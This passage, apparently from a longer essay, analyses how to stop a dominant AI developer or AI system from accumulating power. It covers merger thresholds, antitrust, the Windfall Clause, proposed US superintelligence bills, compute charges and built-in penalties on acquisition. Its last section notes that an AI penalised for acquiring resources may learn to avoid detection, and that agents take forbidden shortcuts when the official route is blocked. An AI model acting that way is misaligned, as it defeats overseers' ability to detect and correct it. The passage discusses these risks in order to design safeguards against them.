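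A break-even calculation shows how these arguments weigh against each other. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real numbers. Suppose that merging the developers leaves the world better off by 1 if the winner moderates, meaning that it stops far short of taking everything it could. If it doesn't, the world is worse off by 4. With a chance p that the winner moderates, merging is worthwhile if p is greater than 4(1 − p), which means that p has to exceed 80 percent. Other ratios give other thresholds:

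| Harm from unchecked dominance, compared with the benefit of ending the race | Chance of moderation needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33 percent |
| Equal | 50 percent |
| Four times as large | 80 percent |
| Ten times as large | 91 percent |

The 80 percent threshold assumes that the loss of 4 already accounts for the benefit of ending the race, which the world would get even under an unchecked winner. If it doesn't, the net loss is 3 and the threshold falls to 75 percent. If China keeps racing and the merger therefore brings only half the expected benefit, the threshold rises from 80 to 89 percent.

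One developer might also win without a merger. Suppose the chance of this is 50 percent, and such a winner would moderate half the time. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.75, and a planned project is better if its chance of moderating is above 65 percent. So the argument that somebody will dominate anyway strengthens the case for merging only if the planned project would be better restrained than the accidental winner.

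Much of the disagreement is about how large the risk from misaligned AI is relative to the risk from concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and they admit that a higher chance could outweigh their worries about concentrated power. Someone who thinks the race will probably kill everyone could support a merger even if the winner had only a one in three chance of moderating its drive to accumulate.

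### Keeping several developers alive

Competition authorities can preserve rivals by blocking mergers and punishing a dominant firm that shuts others out. These policies make sense if rivals hold a dominant agent back, but they prolong the race to accumulate if rivalry creates most of the agent's drive.

Authorities must also decide how to treat partnerships between AI developers and the large technology companies that supply their money and computers. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that these partnerships are most likely an efficient division of labour. If so, breaking them up could leave fewer developers able to compete. Bloomberg Law's *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security* calls for stricter enforcement because the large companies' access to data, talent and computers could let them take control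 of the technology. Both may be right, since a partnership can keep a developer in business and also make it dependent on its partner.

Antitrust law is poorly suited to preventing dominance itself. In the United States, a firm may lawfully become a monopolist by making a better product, and the authorities may let it buy a failing competitor that nobody else will buy. Forethought therefore suggests requiring the leading AI developer to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader would also have to sell other developers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of systems trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best. These rules would keep rivals close behind, which is good if they restrain the leader but bad if a small lead makes it hurry.

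Antitrust law can also hinder safety. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines 14 forms of cooperation between AI developers under European Union law, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. One is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious leader and help it instead. A company can legally make such a promise alone, but rivals that agree to make it together may break the law as soon as they agree, even if none of them ever has to keep it.

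Hua and Belfield say a company that makes this promise should not urge its competitors to do the same. When it has to help the leader, the company should move its researchers to safety work rather than close its laboratory. They also recommend leaving some competition in the market, though they concede that this contradicts the promise's main purpose. Developers who want to check each other's safety should use an independent body, because direct inspection could reveal research plans and trade secrets.

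American law creates a similar problem. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) treats an agreement among AI companies to pause together when a model shows dangerous capabilities as the hardest case. This may be the most useful safety measure, but a court could see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which antitrust law exists to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, and Felstead thinks fear of regulators may be the reason.

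Congress already protects some joint research from the harshest antitrust penalties, but not agreements that limit output. Felstead proposes extending this protection to temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review. Congress could also exempt the sharing of safety information, as it did for cybersecurity in 2015. Without such changes, people who want a slowdown have an avoidable reason to favour a monopoly, because a monopoly can slow down without anyone else's agreement.

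### Promises made before anyone wins

A developer that doesn't know whether it will win may accept limits that a winner would refuse. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. What a company owes would depend on its profits as a share of world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
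|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of its profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion and 20 percent of everything above that, which comes to about $488 billion for the year. The promise is affordable because a company that signs it will probably never have to pay. A company with a 1 percent chance of earning this much four decades later would value the whole commitment at about $650 million when it signed, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

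In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled AI competition and found that companies often benefit from joining a windfall clause, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. Companies that join rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are. But this may not hold for a company that has already won, because it is certain to have to pay, while a company that is only ahead may still lose.

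Jan Leike, who later led OpenAI's alignment research, doubted that anyone could enforce the Windfall Clause. In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profits that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for one year. If the drafters had spent $10 million, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike compared this with a British libel case in which McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars against two people who spent about £30,000, a ratio below a thousand to one.

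One reply to Leike's post is that legal spending has diminishing returns, so a trillion dollars' worth of lawyers would not be much better than a few million dollars' worth. But the winner might not need better lawyers if the contract is weak. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, argues that under English law a developer would usually do better to break the agreement than to keep it. If the developer broke it just before the windfall, a judge might consider the future profits too remote and speculative, and award little. The developer could also sell its technology to a buyer that had never signed the agreement. If a company owed $488 billion, had a 50% chance of being forced to pay, and spent $20 billion on the case, breaking the agreement would cost it $264 billion on average, compared with $488 billion for keeping it.

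The student suggests letting a panel of experts, rather than a judge, estimate the lost profits. Another suggestion is to give the beneficiaries a special class of shares, which a court would be more willing to make the company hand over. Neither is certain to work, and both rely on a court that can still make the winner obey. Like the victors Ikenberry describes, a company may honour its promise if it expects to need other people's trust later, but a completely secure winner has less reason to do so.

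The clause also does little to slow accumulation. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it so that a company always gains by earning more. Because the clause applies to profits, a company could owe less by spending more on research and computers. If managers without rivals tend to build empires, the clause would give them another reason to do so.

### Limits that do not depend on rivals

A legal limit can replace some of the resistance that a dominant agent's rivals used to provide. It doesn't depend on any particular view of what drives the agent, but someone has to be able to enforce it.

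The most ambitious American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that could match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

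The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Roll Call reports that these include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Others oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. The bill would make such agreements a goal of American foreign policy, but the American pause would not depend on them.

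Employees of several leading AI companies supported the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December and will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January.

The act would limit what a developer's AI can do but not how much the developer can own. Another Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The U.S. Senate referred it to a committee in March. The bill would directly restrain a dominant developer's growth, but it would also protect a developer that already had many data centres from newcomers that had none. A limit on the total that any one company may control would avoid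 this problem.

Most compute thresholds are less strict. They impose duties on a developer once it trains a model with more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Such a threshold applies to each model separately, so a company could own a hundred times the computers needed to reach it and train many models just below it. The threshold also weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, after three years a developer can stay under the threshold with a model that would once have needed eight times as much.

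A government could instead charge a developer for every unit of computing it acquires. Compare the lone agent from the earlier example, whose units are worth 10, 9, 8 and so on and cost 2 each, with one for which the next unit is always worth 10:

| Charge | Units taken if use value falls | Units taken if the next unit is always worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | No limit |
| 3 on every unit | 6 | No limit |
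| Nothing on the first unit, 1 on the second, 2 on the third and so on | 5 | 9 |

A flat charge slows an agent that would eventually stop accumulating on its own. To stop an agent that would otherwise keep accumulating, a charge must exceed the value of the next unit, either from the start or eventually. A government that doesn't know which kind of developer it faces should therefore prefer a fixed cap or charges that rise with the developer's total holdings.

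Outside auditors could tell the government whether a developer was obeying these limits. They would matter more after the last rival left, because competitors would no longer be examining the developer's products and hiring its dissatisfied employees. But auditors would then have no comparable developer to judge it against, and would depend on it for access. They can replace rivals only if the law guarantees that access and somebody can stop the developer when the auditors find a problem.

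### Limits inside an AI system

Laws may not restrain an AI system that has become dominant, so its designers would have to limit its drive to accumulate beforehand. They could give it a satiable goal, but as the 32-paperclip example showed, it may still acquire resources to make sure it has succeeded. Designers could reduce this problem by specifying how much certainty is enough. An agent told to be 99 percent sure has no reason to keep checking once it is, provided it has adopted that goal.

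Another approach is to penalise acquisition. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. An agent that seized a power station could do many more things than before, so it would receive a large penalty even if nobody had thought to forbid the seizure. They tested the idea in very simple simulated worlds.

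The table of charges applies here too. A fixed penalty may be enough to restrain an agent whose goal is nearly satisfied, but an agent with an unbounded goal may always gain more by accumulating than it loses to the penalty. Designers also can't impose a penalty as directly as a government imposes a tax. They can subtract points during training whenever they see the system acquire too much, but the system may learn to avoid detection rather than become less inclined to acquire. The simulated agents that took forbidden shortcuts mostly did so when the official procedure was blocked, so designers would need to test a penalty in situations where the system can't complete its task without incurring it.

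If rivalry creates most of the drive to accumulate, a lone AI might be safe with only a weak penalty. If the drive comes from the AI's goals, the penalty has to be enough on its own, because no rival would be left to resist the AI if training had failed.
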